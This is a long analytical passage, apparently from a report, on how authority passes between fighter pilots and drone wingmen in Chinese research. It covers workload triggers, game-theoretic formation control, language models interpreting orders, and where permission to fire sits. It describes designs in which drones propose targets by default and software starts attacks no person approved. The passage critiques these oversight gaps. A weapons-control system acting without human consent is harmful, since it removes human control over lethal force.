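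Authority can also switch back and forth between the pilot and the drones, even if every reading is accurate. In an invented example, flying his own aircraft takes 50 units of the pilot's capacity. Supervising the drones takes another 35 if he approves their routes, and 10 if they choose routes alone. The software passes route decisions to the drones when his total is above 80 and returns them when it is below 80. Passing them to the drones cuts his total from 85 to 60, so the software returns them, which raises his total to 85 and triggers another handover.

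The pilot's workload starts at 85, so the software gives the drones authority over their routes. His workload falls to 60, so the software returns the authority to him, which raises his workload to 85 again. The cycle repeats even though nothing in the battle has changed, and each time he has to work out whether a drone is waiting for him.

Engineers usually solve this with two thresholds. A heating thermostat, for example, switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Here the gap between the thresholds has to be at least 25 units, the amount by which the handover reduces the pilot's workload. If the software hands route decisions to the drones above 80 and returns them to the pilot below 70, it will keep switching, because the workload after the handover is 60. If it returns them below 55, the drones keep the route decisions until the pilot's own flying takes less than 45 units. He can then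 resume approving routes without going above 80.

A minimum time between changes would also stop the cycle, but it could keep a pilot from taking back control of a decision when he needs to. The limit should therefore apply only to changes the software makes. Asking the pilot to confirm every change would keep him informed, but it would add to his workload when he is already overloaded.

### When less work means less awareness

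A workload trigger passes more decisions to the drones when the battle is most dangerous. This relieves the pilot, but he also stops following the decisions he has handed over. The model by Chen and colleagues would support the opposite change, because it gives full autonomy the lowest awareness score. A system with both workload and awareness triggers might therefore need to reduce the pilot's workload and increase his involvement at the same time.

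The best evidence on this problem in the Chinese research comes from civil aviation in Hong Kong. In *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation*, 24 cadet pilots each made three flights in an Airbus A320 simulator, one fully automated, one manual, and one in which they set the engine thrust themselves while the rest stayed automated. Compared with full automation, setting the thrust left the cadets more alert and less drowsy according to their brain signals, and they reacted faster. Their workload did not rise significantly.

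In *How do the levels of automation in flight operations affect pilot*, Yiu, Ng and colleagues (2024) studied 12 cadets in the same three kinds of flight. They worry that pilots who rely on an autopilot become "out-of-the-loop" and can no longer deal with an accident in time.

Both experiments studied cruise flight, where the danger is boredom. A fighter pilot under attack has too much to do, and another task might overwhelm him. But his wingmen may need his consent a few minutes after the attack. By then he has been out of touch with them for a while, like the cadet who has been watching an autopilot.

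Suppose a pilot comes under missile attack and the software lets his drones search for and identify targets alone. Four minutes later he has escaped, and his workload is back to normal. A drone has labelled a vehicle as a missile launcher and requests permission to fire. By the workload measure, he is ready to decide. But he did not see how the drone identified the vehicle or whether other vehicles were nearby, and the request includes only the drone's conclusion. If he approves the request immediately, he will do so without having checked anything.

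A better design would treat returning authority to the pilot as a separate task. The drone would hold its fire while the display showed what had changed, which sensor had identified the vehicle and how certain the identification was. An eye tracker could confirm that the pilot had looked at the evidence, but not that he had understood it. The target may escape during this delay.

Trust in the automation complicates the choice of trigger. Wang, Fang and colleagues at Beijing Jiaotong University found in *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance* that trust influenced how much workload operators reported when the automation failed. They suggest that designers could raise trust through training and better systems. An operator who trusts reliable automation can safely spend less effort checking it, but if the automation is unreliable, a low workload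 rating may mean he has stopped looking for mistakes. Che and colleagues report a similar worry that cockpit assistants can make pilots less careful about safety and lead them to fly riskier manoeuvres.

When a pilot is overloaded, his drones can take over routes and formation-keeping but still wait for his decision to fire. Chen and colleagues' five levels do not allow this division because each level applies to the whole team. Chen and colleagues also treat consent and exception as near substitutes, advising either one when awareness matters. But if the pilot misses a request to fire, the drones hold fire under consent and shoot under exception.

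## Passing control of the formation between pilot and drones

A workload trigger shifts authority when a reading crosses a threshold. Game theory instead offers a way to divide the work according to what each side tries to minimize. A paper by Huo and Duan of Beihang University, published online in 2025 and in print in April 2026, uses a Stackelberg game to transfer formation control between a pilot and a swarm of drones. Formation control means keeping aircraft in set positions relative to one another and changing the formation's shape when necessary.

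### A game in which one side moves first

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described such games in the 1930s, for markets in which one firm sets its output before its rival does. A leader commits to an action. The follower sees it and picks the reply that is best for itself. The leader can predict that reply, so it chooses its action with the reply in mind:

follower's reply to a: R(a) = the action b that minimises J<sub>F</sub>(a, b)

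leader's choice: the action a that minimises J<sub>L</sub>(a, R(a))

Here J<sub>L</sub> and J<sub>F</sub> are the costs to the leader and the follower. The resulting pair of choices is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

*CoNav-UAV* (2026) applies the game to two drones at different altitudes. The leader sends the follower to search for targets, picking destinations from which the follower can reach them. The drones have different objectives, so the leader has to predict the follower's response rather than assume that it shares its objective.

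*A linear-quadratic partially observed Stackelberg stochastic differential game with multiple followers* (2024) models formation flying. The leader tracks the planned path, and the followers use relative positions and velocities to keep a fixed distance from the leader. The model also includes random disturbances.

### What the Beihang method contains

Huo and Duan first sort the ways the crewed aircraft and the swarm can work together into five levels of formation autonomy. They then use the game to design the transfer of authority and give the swarm a control law for each level. A control law is a formula that turns measurements into steering commands. A simple one might make a drone accelerate in proportion to how far it has fallen behind its place in the formation.

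The paper's public abstract does not define the five levels, give any cost functions or control formulas, or identify the leader. The levels may resemble the five in Chen and colleagues' model of pilot awareness, which run from manual control to full autonomy, but the abstract does not confirm this. They are different from Zhang and colleagues' five coordination levels, which grade the whole team.

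An earlier paper, *Three-Dimension Cluster Space Formation Control of Manned/Unmanned Aerial Team* (Huo and Duan, 2024), gives a better idea of what the pilot might control. It presents a method that lets one operator in the crewed aircraft supervise several drones as a single formation. "Cluster space" means describing the group by its overall position, orientation and shape instead of listing where each drone is.

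Three drones, for example, have nine position coordinates between them. The same positions can also be described with three numbers for the centre of the group, three for its orientation and three for its shape. To turn the whole formation, the operator changes one orientation number, and software works out a path for each drone.

### When the pilot's effort becomes more expensive

The costs and levels in this example are invented and much simpler than those of a real formation. The drones are 10 metres out of position. The pilot leads by correcting p metres with his own commands, and the drones then correct d metres by themselves. Both sides dislike the error that remains, and each also pays for its own effort:

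pilot's cost = (10 − p − d)² + c × p²

drones' cost = (10 − p − d)² + d²

The number c is the weight given to the pilot's effort, and d² represents the fuel the drones use. Under these terms, the drones do best by correcting half of whatever error the pilot leaves. If the pilot corrects 2 metres of a 10-metre error, the drones correct 4 of the remaining 8, leaving an error of 4 metres.

The pilot can choose between three levels of autonomy. The last three columns give his cost at three prices, with the lowest in bold.

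| Level | Pilot corrects | Drones correct | Error left | Cost at c = 0.25 | Cost at c = 1 | Cost at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | **12.5** | 31.25 | 81.25 |
| Medium | 2 m | 4 m | 4 m | 17 | **20** | 28 |
| High | 0 m | 5 m | 5 m | 25 | 25 | **25** |

In quiet flight the pilot has attention to spare, so the weight on his effort is small and the low level is best. If an enemy fighter appears and the weight rises to 1, control moves to the medium level. At a weight of 3, the drones do all the correcting. The formation gets looser as this happens, and the remaining error doubles from 2.5 to 5 metres.

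The level changes at prices of about 0.46 and 2.25. If the price hovered around either value, the level would switch back and forth, as it can when a workload reading hovers around a single threshold. Penalizing each change would reduce this switching.

### Which side leads

Huo and Duan write that they use the Stackelberg model "for the Nash equilibrium solution". This combination is unusual because neither side in a Nash equilibrium can do better by changing only its own choice, while a Stackelberg leader often could.

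If the pilot in the example may correct any distance, not just 5, 2 or 0 metres, he still leads with 2 metres at a price of 1. The drones reply with 4, which gives him a cost of 20. If the drones' 4 metres were fixed, he could reduce his cost to 18 by correcting 3 metres. If both sides chose at the same time, each would correct about 3.3 metres, and his cost would be about 22. He does better as leader because he can correct less, knowing that the drones will correct more.

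There are at least two ways to reconcile a leader-follower solution with a Nash equilibrium. One is to have the drones reach a Nash equilibrium among themselves in reply to the leader. *Leader–Follower Formation Reconfiguration Control for Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Multiplayer Stackelberg–Nash Game* (2025), by engineers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses a combined game to change the formation of fixed-wing drones. The other is to count the drones' whole rule for replying as their choice, rather than the single reply they end up making, so that the leader-follower solution is also a Nash equilibrium.

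The result also depends on who leads. In a game, the leader is the side that commits first, which need not be the pilot even though he commands the team. Some researchers on shared control of cars make the machine the leader, so that it can guide the driver towards the reaction it has predicted. In the example, at a price of 1, drones that led would correct 2 metres and leave the pilot to correct 4, twice his share when he leads, with nothing else changed.

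### Who may change the level

A pilot may have authority over the formation at a given moment without having the authority to choose the level. *Cooperative interface of a swarm of UAVs* (2008) calls the right to select the operating mode a second level of authority sharing, and notes that operators and machines could prefer different modes. In the worked example, the pilot appears to choose the level, but on a real aircraft software would have to do the calculation and might also make the change. Whoever decided how heavily to count the pilot's effort would then share in the decision, as would whoever set the weights in a fuzzy cognitive map.

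Huo and Duan refer to "dynamic control authority transfer" in their abstract but do not say there whether the pilot can refuse or reverse a transfer. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) include that possibility in their model of shared control in *Flip-Team*. They criticise methods that blend human and machine commands or switch by rules of thumb for lacking theoretical guarantees and not accounting for how a transfer of authority unfolds.

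In this model, the human and machine share one objective, unlike the two sides in the worked example. The system's state includes who is in control, along with quantities such as position and speed, so a plan can account for who has control now and who will have it next. The human can also override the machine. The model treats an override as a chance event, so the best switching policy accounts for that possibility.

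For systems with linear motion and quadratic costs, Banik and Hovakimyan derive formulas for this policy that do not depend on the system's exact position or speed, so they are quick to compute, which is useful in flight. *CoNav-UAV*, by contrast, improves the leader and the follower in turn, because recalculating the follower's best reply to every possible leader took too much computation.

Game theory can also be used to model whether the pilot trusts the machine. Che and colleagues describe a model by Zhang, Sun and Zhang in which a cockpit system may or may not intervene, and the crew may or may not trust its decisions. Which combination is stable depends on how likely the crew is to make a mistake and how fast the workload changes.

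### The claimed fall in the pilot's workload

Huo and Duan report that in simulation their method achieved optimal formation changes over time and reduced the pilot's control workload. Their abstract gives no figure for the reduction and mentions neither participants nor a questionnaire, so the reduction was probably computed rather than measured with human pilots, although a simulation can include a person at the controls.

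Related work suggests that such a calculation might count the operations an operator has to carry out. *Cluster Space Formation of Manned/Unmanned Aerial Team via Generalized Homogenization Control*, a conference paper in Beihang's research listing, argues that describing a swarm as a cluster reduces the operator's workload by requiring fewer operations. Like the workload claim for limited intervention, this argument leaves out the effort of monitoring.

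A computed reduction can also follow directly from the designer's assumptions. In the worked example, raising the penalty on the pilot's correction from 0.25 to 1 cuts that correction from 5 metres to 2, or by 60%. The calculation is correct, but it would give the same result for a pilot who found the handover confusing and worked harder than before.

### Shared control tested on people

Che and colleagues asked people about their workload in the spin-recovery test at AVIC's flight-control institute. Their paper also sets out a three-layer architecture for dividing work between a person and a flight-control system. The person handles knowledge, the system handles skills, and both handle rules.

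In a spin, the pilot judges what the aircraft is doing and which kind of spin it is in, then moves the stick and pedals. The machine also identifies the type of spin, using sensor readings, and calculates a recovery strategy and commands for the engine and control surfaces.

Che and colleagues distinguish several ways of combining a human and a machine. In traded control, either side can have full control and hands it over under specific circumstances. In direct shared control, both give commands at the same time. Huo and Duan's title includes both "shared" and "transfer", so their levels may combine the two. The spin test used shared control:

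command = α × pilot's command + (1 − α) × machine's command

Che and colleagues do not print the value of α, the pilot's fixed share.

The simulation used an aircraft model based on wind-tunnel tests of spins to make it realistic. Each of the five drone pilots had three practice flights. The aircraft flew level until the simulator made it stall at a random time between one and five minutes after the start. The pilot then tried to recover, either with screen prompts alone or with the machine's commands blended into his own. The percentages are consistent with four attempts per pilot in each condition.

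| Pilot | Workload, prompts only | Workload, blended control | Recoveries, prompts only | Recoveries, blended control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.33 | 59.33 | 0% | 75% |
| 2 | 79.67 | 59.16 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 66.67 | 56.33 | 25% | 100% |
| 4 | 77.33 | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 71 | 52.67 | 0% | 100% |

With four attempts per pilot, this amounts to one recovery in 20 with prompts alone and 19 in 20 with blended control. The average workload score fell from 75.4 to 47.5. Pilot 4's score of 10 with blended control is far below the others and could be a misprint, but the average without that pilot still fell from 74.9 to 56.9.

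A difference this large in recoveries is unlikely to be due to chance, even with five people, but it is less clear that collaboration caused it. The pilots almost never recovered the aircraft without the software, but Che and colleagues did not test the software alone. If it could have recovered the aircraft 20 times out of 20, involving the pilots made the result slightly worse.

The fall in workload scores may also partly reflect success rather than lighter work. The questionnaire, a modified NASA-TLX, covers performance and frustration as well as effort, and someone who has just failed to recover four times will probably give poor ratings for performance and frustration.

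Che and colleagues argue that the success rate alone does not capture how much assistance relieves the pilot, so they judge the benefit by both workload and flying performance, without combining the two into a single score. They write that their method can so far compare only two arrangements at a time. For more than two, they suggest the analytic hierarchy process, which ranks options by comparing them in pairs and weighting the criteria. They also want to try the architecture on more complex tasks, such as search and rescue.

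### Control of flight and control of weapons

Both papers deal with authority over flight. Huo and Duan's covers the positions and shape of a formation, and Che and colleagues' covers the recovery of one aircraft. Huo and Duan's abstract does not mention weapons. Che and colleagues' simulator can calculate a payload's trajectory, but their division of work includes no weapons function and their test involved only the spin.

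Che and colleagues cite research in which pilots wanted more direct control of their own aircraft but cared less about how a drone flies than about whether it can support the mission.

Control of the formation affects whether a pilot can use a weapon, even when only the pilot may approve a shot. For example, the drones might take over the formation while the pilot is busy and spread out to avoid a radar. If the drone carrying the missile moves out of range of its target, the pilot still has the authority to fire but can't use it until the drone flies back.

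## Commands in ordinary language and permission to fire

A pilot steers a formation by adjusting numbers that set its position and shape, but he could also tell each drone what to do in a sentence, such as "search for targets in the direction of 30 degrees". In *Manned and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cooperative Combat Framework* (2024), Shi Hanyue, Li Shaowei and colleagues turn such sentences into action with a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to interpret and produce ordinary language. The engineers work at Beihang University and the aircraft maker AVIC Chengdu, and presented the framework at an aeronautics congress in Florence in September 2024.

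The engineers considered putting a second person in the cockpit to direct the drones, but this would make a fighter heavier and less agile. They expect pilots to move from flying a drone by hand to telling it which manoeuvre to make, and finally to giving it a whole task. The drone has to request permission before risky actions such as firing a weapon. The engineers present this as a way to reduce conflicts with ethics and law.

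### From a sentence to a stored policy

Before take-off, engineers load the drone with a library of policies, which are prepared routines for particular tasks. The language model doesn't fly the drone or invent tactics. The air-combat version has eight policies: flying in formation, breaking away from an enemy, searching, launching a missile, guiding it, taking over the guidance of another aircraft's missile, evading a missile and avoiding a collision. Most policies have a default successor, which the drone starts next if it has no other order.

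When a sentence arrives, software on the drone inserts it into a fixed question about whether this aircraft has to carry out the order. The model must answer 1 for yes or 0 for no. If the answer is 1, the model receives a second question with a list of policies and must give the number of the best match, which the drone then runs. A misunderstood order can therefore start the wrong policy, but only one that the engineers wrote.

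The answers to these two questions show who should act and what kind of task it is, but not what the target is. Shi and colleagues don't explain how the drone extracts the target from the sentence. For an order to attack, identifying the target matters as much as finding the right policy.

The model also checks the drone's progress. Nearly every step in a policy has a condition that ends it. For example, a climb to 8,000 metres ends when the drone is within 100 metres of that height. The software sends the model a prompt containing the drone's current state, the condition and a question about whether the step should end. In the paper's example, the drone is at 5,000 metres and the question already includes the difference of 3,000 metres. One line of ordinary code could make this comparison with no risk of misreading it.

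The drone reports to the pilot at nine kinds of event:

- it detects a target
- it loses a target
- it prepares to launch a weapon
- it has launched one
- it receives a missile warning
- it finds a fault in its equipment
- it drops below 2,000 metres
- it moves to a new step
- it completes its task

The reports appear as changes in icons and text, including flashing and changes of colour.

### The four steps of a launch

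The launch policy has four steps.

| Step | What the drone does | What ends the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turns towards the target | Its heading is within 10 degrees of the target's direction |
| 2 | Switches on its radar, tracks the target and locks on | It has information about the target |
| 3 | Asks the crewed aircraft for permission to launch | The pilot grants permission |
| 4 | Launches a missile | The launch succeeds |

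The third step is the only one in any of the published policies that ends with a pilot's consent. Shi and colleagues' list of what each aircraft can do fits this rule. Both the crewed aircraft and the drones can launch missiles, but only the crewed aircraft can confirm an attack. This puts firing at the permission level, without the rare veto that Luan and colleagues allowed for weapons in 2008.

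The request for permission to fire is the only thing in the drone's default loop that keeps it from making an attack nobody ordered. A search ends when the drone discovers a new target, and the default policy after a search is a launch. If the pilot sends a drone to look for aircraft and gives no further orders, the drone will turn towards what it finds, lock its radar on and ask to fire. After a launch, it guides the missile and then goes back to searching.

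The default also gives the drone some influence over target choice. Shi and colleagues reserve target allocation for the pilot, but a drone that goes from searching to launching by itself has already picked a target to propose. They don't explain which one it picks if two appear together. If formation flying were the default after a search, the pilot would have to order an attack before a drone could ask to carry it out. This would protect the pilot's choice of target but require an extra order at a busy moment.

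### What the drone does without asking

Two defensive policies start automatically. When the drone receives a missile warning, it turns away from the missile and flies straight at top speed until all warnings stop. When a friendly aircraft comes within 1,000 metres, the drone turns away until the two are farther apart than that. Both policies interrupt whatever the drone is doing, because Shi and colleagues want it to react quickly and safely. The drone could be destroyed while waiting for approval, which is a greater risk than the time and position it usually loses by turning unnecessarily.

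Afterwards, the drone resumes its previous task without the pilot's involvement. This is harmless if it was searching, but a missile warning could also interrupt a launch the pilot has just approved. After evading for a minute, the drone would resume the launch policy. Shi and colleagues don't specify whether it would request approval again or fire on the old approval, though a friendly aircraft could have moved close to the target in the meantime.

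Guidance of a missile in flight can also pass from one aircraft to another without permission. The radar-guided missiles in this model need an aircraft to keep sending them the target's position and velocity until their own radar takes over near the target. If the updates stop, the missiles estimate where the target has gone. To avoid this, guidance passes automatically to another aircraft when the first can no longer send updates. The pilot can also order a drone to take over.

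The transfer doesn't add a new attack, but none of the eight policies is for calling off a missile already in flight. A missile destroys itself if it flies too long or becomes too slow, but Shi and colleagues mention no order from the pilot that would destroy it.

### One engagement with the clock stopped

Shi and colleagues describe a single simulated engagement, in which one crewed aircraft and two drones faced two crewed fighters about 150 km away. All five aircraft used an open-source flight model of the American F-16. The drones had a lower top speed, shorter-range radar and four missiles each instead of eight. The enemy pilots were software that followed fixed rules, such as firing as soon as a target came within range.

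The pilot's side first sent the drones to search 20 degrees to the left and right. Once the crewed aircraft had detected both fighters, each drone received an order to attack one of them. The launch orders therefore came from the pilot's side, and the account does not show a drone going from search to attack by default.

At about 85 km, the crewed aircraft fired one missile at each fighter. The drones asked for permission to fire, received it and launched their own missiles. At about 60 km, the crewed aircraft turned away and ordered the drones to guide its two missiles as well as theirs. Missiles hit both fighters.

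Stealth probably contributed more to this result than language did. In the simulation, the drones had a frontal radar cross-section of 0.01 square metres, compared with 1 square metre for the crewed aircraft. Detection range grows with the fourth root of this area, so the fighters could detect the crewed aircraft at 120 km but an approaching drone only at about 38 km. The drones could keep guiding missiles undetected after the crewed aircraft had left, and they could have done the same if their orders had come from buttons.

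The engagement was also an easy test of the language model. Shi and colleagues want pilots to use "non-standard natural language", but the commands followed a template of drone number, target number and policy description. The model had to match that description to a list containing nearly the same words. In a real fight, a pilot might say "Two, take the one on the left", which the model could interpret only with information about which drone is "Two" and what the pilot can see.

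The model was Spark 3.5 Max, from the Chinese company iFLYTEK. The researchers set it to always choose the most likely next piece of text, which makes its answers more consistent. They call its responses quick, stable and reliable, but give no error rate. Much more capable models have appeared since 2024, so a current one might handle looser orders better.

The simulation paused whenever someone typed a command, and the researchers ignored the time the language model took to answer. They also assumed a data link with no delay, lost data or limit on capacity. At a combined speed of Mach 2, the two sides would close from 85 to 60 km in about 40 seconds. In that time, the pilot would have to fire two missiles, start a dive, consider two requests to fire and give two orders about guidance. Time pressure like this is the main reason for giving orders by voice, and the pause removed it.

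The operator controlled the crewed aircraft by typing codes for its manoeuvres, weapons and radar, rather than by flying it. According to the abstract, the framework reduces the pilot's burden, but the researchers did not measure anyone's workload. They also did not test any case in which the pilot refused a request, so the drones only had to wait for approval.

### Who checks that the pilot said yes

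The mission manager, the part of the drone's software that contains the language model, sends the crewed aircraft a request for permission. Shi and colleagues do not say which component checks the reply.

In the paper's general procedure, the language model determines when a step ends. The request step ends when the pilot grants permission, so if the procedure applies to this step too, the language model determines whether the pilot has granted it. This is an inference from two parts of the paper, and the researchers may have built a separate check that they did not describe.

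If the inference is right, a misread sentence could release a missile. Suppose the pilot answers, "You're cleared once the airliner is out of the way." The model must output 1 or 0. If it outputs 1, the drone moves to the launch step while the airliner is still in the way. A more capable model would make this mistake less often, but the pilot still couldn't know how the model had interpreted his answer until the drone fired.

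The "weapon launch preparation" event triggers the request for permission, but it occurs when the drone's launch command is already set to true. Something must then stop that command from reaching the missile until permission arrives, and the paper doesn't show what.

As with a fuzzy cognitive map, a safer design would put the check on permission to fire outside the language model. The pilot could press a button that sends an approval for one drone and one target, and the weapon system would check for that signal before firing. The language model could still draft the request and explain it.

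### When the pilot refuses or cannot answer

The only published outcome of the drone's request to fire is that permission is granted. Taken literally, this means that if the drone gets no reply, it keeps waiting and does not fire its missile.

A refusal would have the same effect as silence, because it doesn't end the step either. The drone would keep waiting for permission that the pilot has already denied. By this stage it has turned towards the target, and if it holds its course at top speed, it gets about 15 km closer every minute, not counting the enemy's own movement.

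The pilot could order the drone to break away, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of when a new order takes effect. According to the abstract, a drone continues its task until it finishes or receives a new instruction. According to the description of the task queue, the drone handles orders in the sequence they arrive, starting each when the previous one ends. A refused launch never ends, so an order to break away would wait behind it indefinitely under the queue's rule. In the test, the drones switched from guiding their own missiles to taking over others when ordered, which suggests that new orders can interrupt a task, but Shi and colleagues do not give the rule for this.

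Even if the drone resumed searching after a refusal, it might soon send another request about the same target. It registers a detection whenever its radar picks up more targets than it did a moment earlier. If the refused target drops off the radar and reappears, the count rises and the drone may treat the target as new. To prevent repeated requests, the software would have to record which targets the pilot has refused and how long each refusal lasts.

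The launch table has no separate branch for a lost link, which also isn't among the nine events that the drone reports. If the drone follows the table literally, it holds fire, so jamming would stop it from firing, as it would a drone with manual weapons in the 2008 scheme. The table also has no instructions for the drone to go home or move somewhere the link might work again. The simulated link covered 200 km with no losses, so the test didn't include this situation.

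### Newer language models as interpreters

Language models have not become a standard part of Chinese research on teams of pilots and unmanned wingmen. Lü and colleagues, for instance, do not mention them in the abstract of their 2026 paper on an architecture for air combat. But several groups have used newer models to connect people with drones, and the work most similar to a pilot commanding wingmen is on disaster rescue.

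Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, use Qwen-14B-Chat, a Chinese language model, to plan for three small drones. An operator can make a request by speaking or by marking a map or image. The model turns the request into a structured description of the task, then into a plan written as computer code. Before the plan runs, the operator sees a short summary and can inspect the model's reasoning and the code.

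Unlike the 2024 launch policy, this system provides for the operator rejecting a plan. If he does, perhaps because he knows about a sudden wind, his correction becomes a high-priority condition and the model plans again. The drones do nothing until he explicitly confirms a plan.

The researchers, at Northwestern Polytechnical University, also tested the system with people. Ten drone operators, from novices to experts, each tried four methods of control in ten simulated disaster scenes, for a total of 400 trials. Compared with a conventional command interface, the new system cut task time by about 64% and the operators' NASA-TLX workload scores by 42.9%. In a summary of the results, Ji and colleagues report a success rate of 94%, against 11% for methods that used a language model directly. The gap suggests that the structure around a model matters a great deal, but it doesn't separate the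 effect of human confirmation from that of the planning software.

Confirmation removes only the errors that the operator notices, and a tired operator may read the summary and skip the code. Ji and colleagues therefore overstate its effect when they write that it completely removes the risk of errors from the language model during execution. The operator also approves the whole plan before the drones set off, and approval given that early would not be enough to authorize a shot at a moving target.

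Speed may be less of an obstacle than it was. *Research on the Construction and Resource Optimization* (2025), from the Air Force Engineering University, Beihang and other institutions, describes a command system for drones in rescue and inspection work. It reports a delay of 156 milliseconds for a small language model running close to the drones instead of in a distant data centre. At that speed, a drone could quickly match an order to a policy. But the system relies on 5G mobile networks, which a fighter over enemy territory would not have.

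In civilian work, *Natural language based control of integrated aerial platform* combines cloud models with local ones because networks fluctuate and the control code a model writes may be wrong.

Engineers can also use a language model before the fight. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An intelligent modeling method for aircraft formation behaviors integrating LLM technology*, use one to build the rules that simulated aircraft follow. The model turns a description of tactics into a set of states and the transitions between them, and software then finds a matching behaviour for each state. They designed this for simulation, not for live orders from a pilot. An engineer could correct a bad rule before any aircraft used it, which is impossible when a model interprets an order during an engagement.

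### From interpreter to commander

Other researchers let the model choose the tactics as well. *Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander* (2025), a study of unmanned ground vehicles, describes a model that "no longer serves as a semantic interpreter, but evolves into a central commander". Because a pilot's sentence no longer starts each action, a designer who wants human consent has to require it at another point.

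In electronic warfare, a commander of this kind may act too quickly for a pilot to approve each action. Stephen Chen's *J-20 designer arms electronic warfare drones with generative AI* describes a Chinese language model that can direct a drone to attack an enemy's radar or communications. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the system could adapt its attack strategy up to ten times a second in tests. The pilot could instead authorise jamming against a particular radar and leave the adjustments to the drone, but this approach would suit missiles poorly because each one can kill people.

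The most detailed test of a language model in command comes from Zhejiang University and AVIC's aircraft design institute in Chengdu. In *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, Zou, Ding and colleagues simulated an attack on a defended facility with more than 300 units, most of them small drones released from carrier aircraft. Every 30 seconds, the software sent the model a text description of the situation, and the model returned orders to move, attack or transport units.

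Zou and colleagues compared four language models with two other methods. They ran each 50 times and scored each run by the value of enemy units destroyed minus the value of friendly units lost. The best language model, OpenAI's o1-mini, averaged about 3,109. A conventional algorithm for assigning units to targets scored slightly higher, at about 3,257. DeepSeek-V3 scored about 1,801 because it often ignored nearby threats and ordered units straight at the facility. With GPT-3.5, scores fell as the time between decisions grew, so the delay that Shi and colleagues left out of their simulation can affect the outcome of a battle.

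The researchers also counted mistakes in 300 replies and 5,000 orders per model.

| Model | Replies in the wrong format | Orders naming an invalid unit | Orders a unit could not carry out | Orders with values out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0.48% | 0.24% | 0.78% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 0.18% | 0.26% | 1.66% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7% | 5.32% | 7.08% | 12.60% |
| o1-mini | 0% | 1.32% | 0.52% | 0.26% |

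The software throws away replies in the wrong format, ignores orders to units that don't exist and moves impossible destinations to the nearest possible one. The newer models made far fewer of these errors than GPT-3.5, but the counts cover only errors that a program can recognise. An order to attack the wrong target passes every check if the target exists and the order has the right form.

Before a unit attacks, the software checks its distance and angle to the target, the time since its last attack and its remaining ammunition. Zou and colleagues do not describe any step where a person approves the attack. Units that are moving or waiting can also respond to nearby targets automatically, so some attacks begin without even an order from the language model.

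## Whether weapons release can move to the machine

In Zou and colleagues' swarm simulation, software starts attacks that no person has approved. The simulation has no pilot, so it isn't an argument for taking that decision away from one. Four points in each paper allow a comparison with schemes that do have a pilot: whether weapons release is a separate function, who holds it at the start, what would shift it to someone else, and what happens if the pilot doesn't answer or the link fails.

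Two papers directly address who authorizes weapons release. Luan and colleagues set weapon authorization at "manual and rarely veto", and Shi and colleagues require the drone to request permission before it launches a missile. Papers on attack decisions and simulated air combat are harder to classify, because a simulated drone can shoot down an enemy without anyone in the model deciding to fire.

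### When a drone decides to attack

Three of the four engineers who developed limited intervention went on to study a drone's attack decisions. The 2017 model by Chen and colleagues uses a fuzzy cognitive map with three layers, which process information, reason about the decision and interact with a human. It is meant to make more use of the drone's own decision-making and give its operator less to do. They tested the model in simulation and concluded that it would help a drone fight independently under supervisory control, in which a person oversees the drone instead of steering it.

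An attack decision can include the choice of target, weapon, direction of attack and timing. The paper's abstract doesn't list these choices or mention who releases the weapon.

Whether weapons release can move to the machine depends on how the drone uses the layer that interacts with the human. If the drone uses it to request approval, it holds fire when the operator is silent. If it only reports its plans and receives corrections, the attack goes ahead unless the operator intervenes. Both designs are forms of supervisory control. The aim of reducing the operator's work is some reason to expect few requests, but not proof.

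The 2015 scheme of limited intervention leaves the same question open.

### A simulated fight with no decision to fire

Liu and colleagues' 2023 study of limited supervision describes a whole air battle but no decision to fire. Four red drones fight four blue drones, while the red side's crewed aircraft stays behind its drones, outside the enemy's effective range, and jams the blue drones' radars.

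A red drone can only turn left, turn right or fly straight on, and it keeps to each choice for a fixed interval, which is three seconds in the paper's settings. It tries to approach an enemy from the side or from behind, because the drones on both sides carry jammers that point forward. It has no launch command. If an enemy is within 60 km and inside the drone's radar beam, which is 60 degrees wide, the software calculates the chance of a hit:

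chance of a hit = δ × e<sup>−bd</sup> + w

Here d is the distance to the enemy, and b and w are constants. The factor δ is 1 if only the attacker has the other drone in its radar beam, and 0.5 if each has the other. A third value, 0.1, represents jamming by the crewed aircraft. The printed formula applies this value to the red drones' own attacks. This is probably a mistake, since the text describes jamming as reducing the enemy's chance of a successful attack.

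In the model, a hit depends on position and chance. The model doesn't represent launches or requests to launch, so a pilot has nothing to approve or veto. Jamming makes hits less likely but never interrupts the crewed aircraft's orders, so the model doesn't cover a lost link either.

The crewed aircraft chooses the rule the drones use to pick targets. The software uses distance and angle to score each red drone's advantage over each blue drone and the threat that blue drone poses to it. Under one rule, each red drone targets the enemy over which it has the greatest advantage. Under another, it targets the enemy that threatens it most. A third rule combines the two scores.

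The following scores are invented. Threats are negative, as in the paper, so the lowest number is the greatest threat.

| Red drone | Advantage over blue A | Advantage over blue B | Threat from blue A | Threat from blue B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Under the advantage rule, both red drones target blue A. If the pilot switches to the threat rule, both turn towards blue B. He has redirected the whole attack with one choice, but he hasn't approved either target individually. Under the formulas, several drones can pick the same enemy and leave another alone, as happens here with both rules.

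Liu and colleagues solve much of the workload problem by having an autopilot do most of the flying in the crewed aircraft, so that the pilot can watch the battle and adjust the drones' tactics. This assumes that the pilot can stay out of danger, since he could hardly leave dodging missiles to an ordinary autopilot.

The paper criticises an earlier group of simulations for ignoring human decisions on both sides, which may make those simulations unrealistic. But it doesn't describe a person choosing the targeting rule in its own tests or say when the rule changed.

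The red side won about half of 20 simulated fights without the crewed aircraft, and significantly more often in another 20 with it. The aircraft both jammed and took part in the decisions, so the comparison can't show how much the decisions helped.

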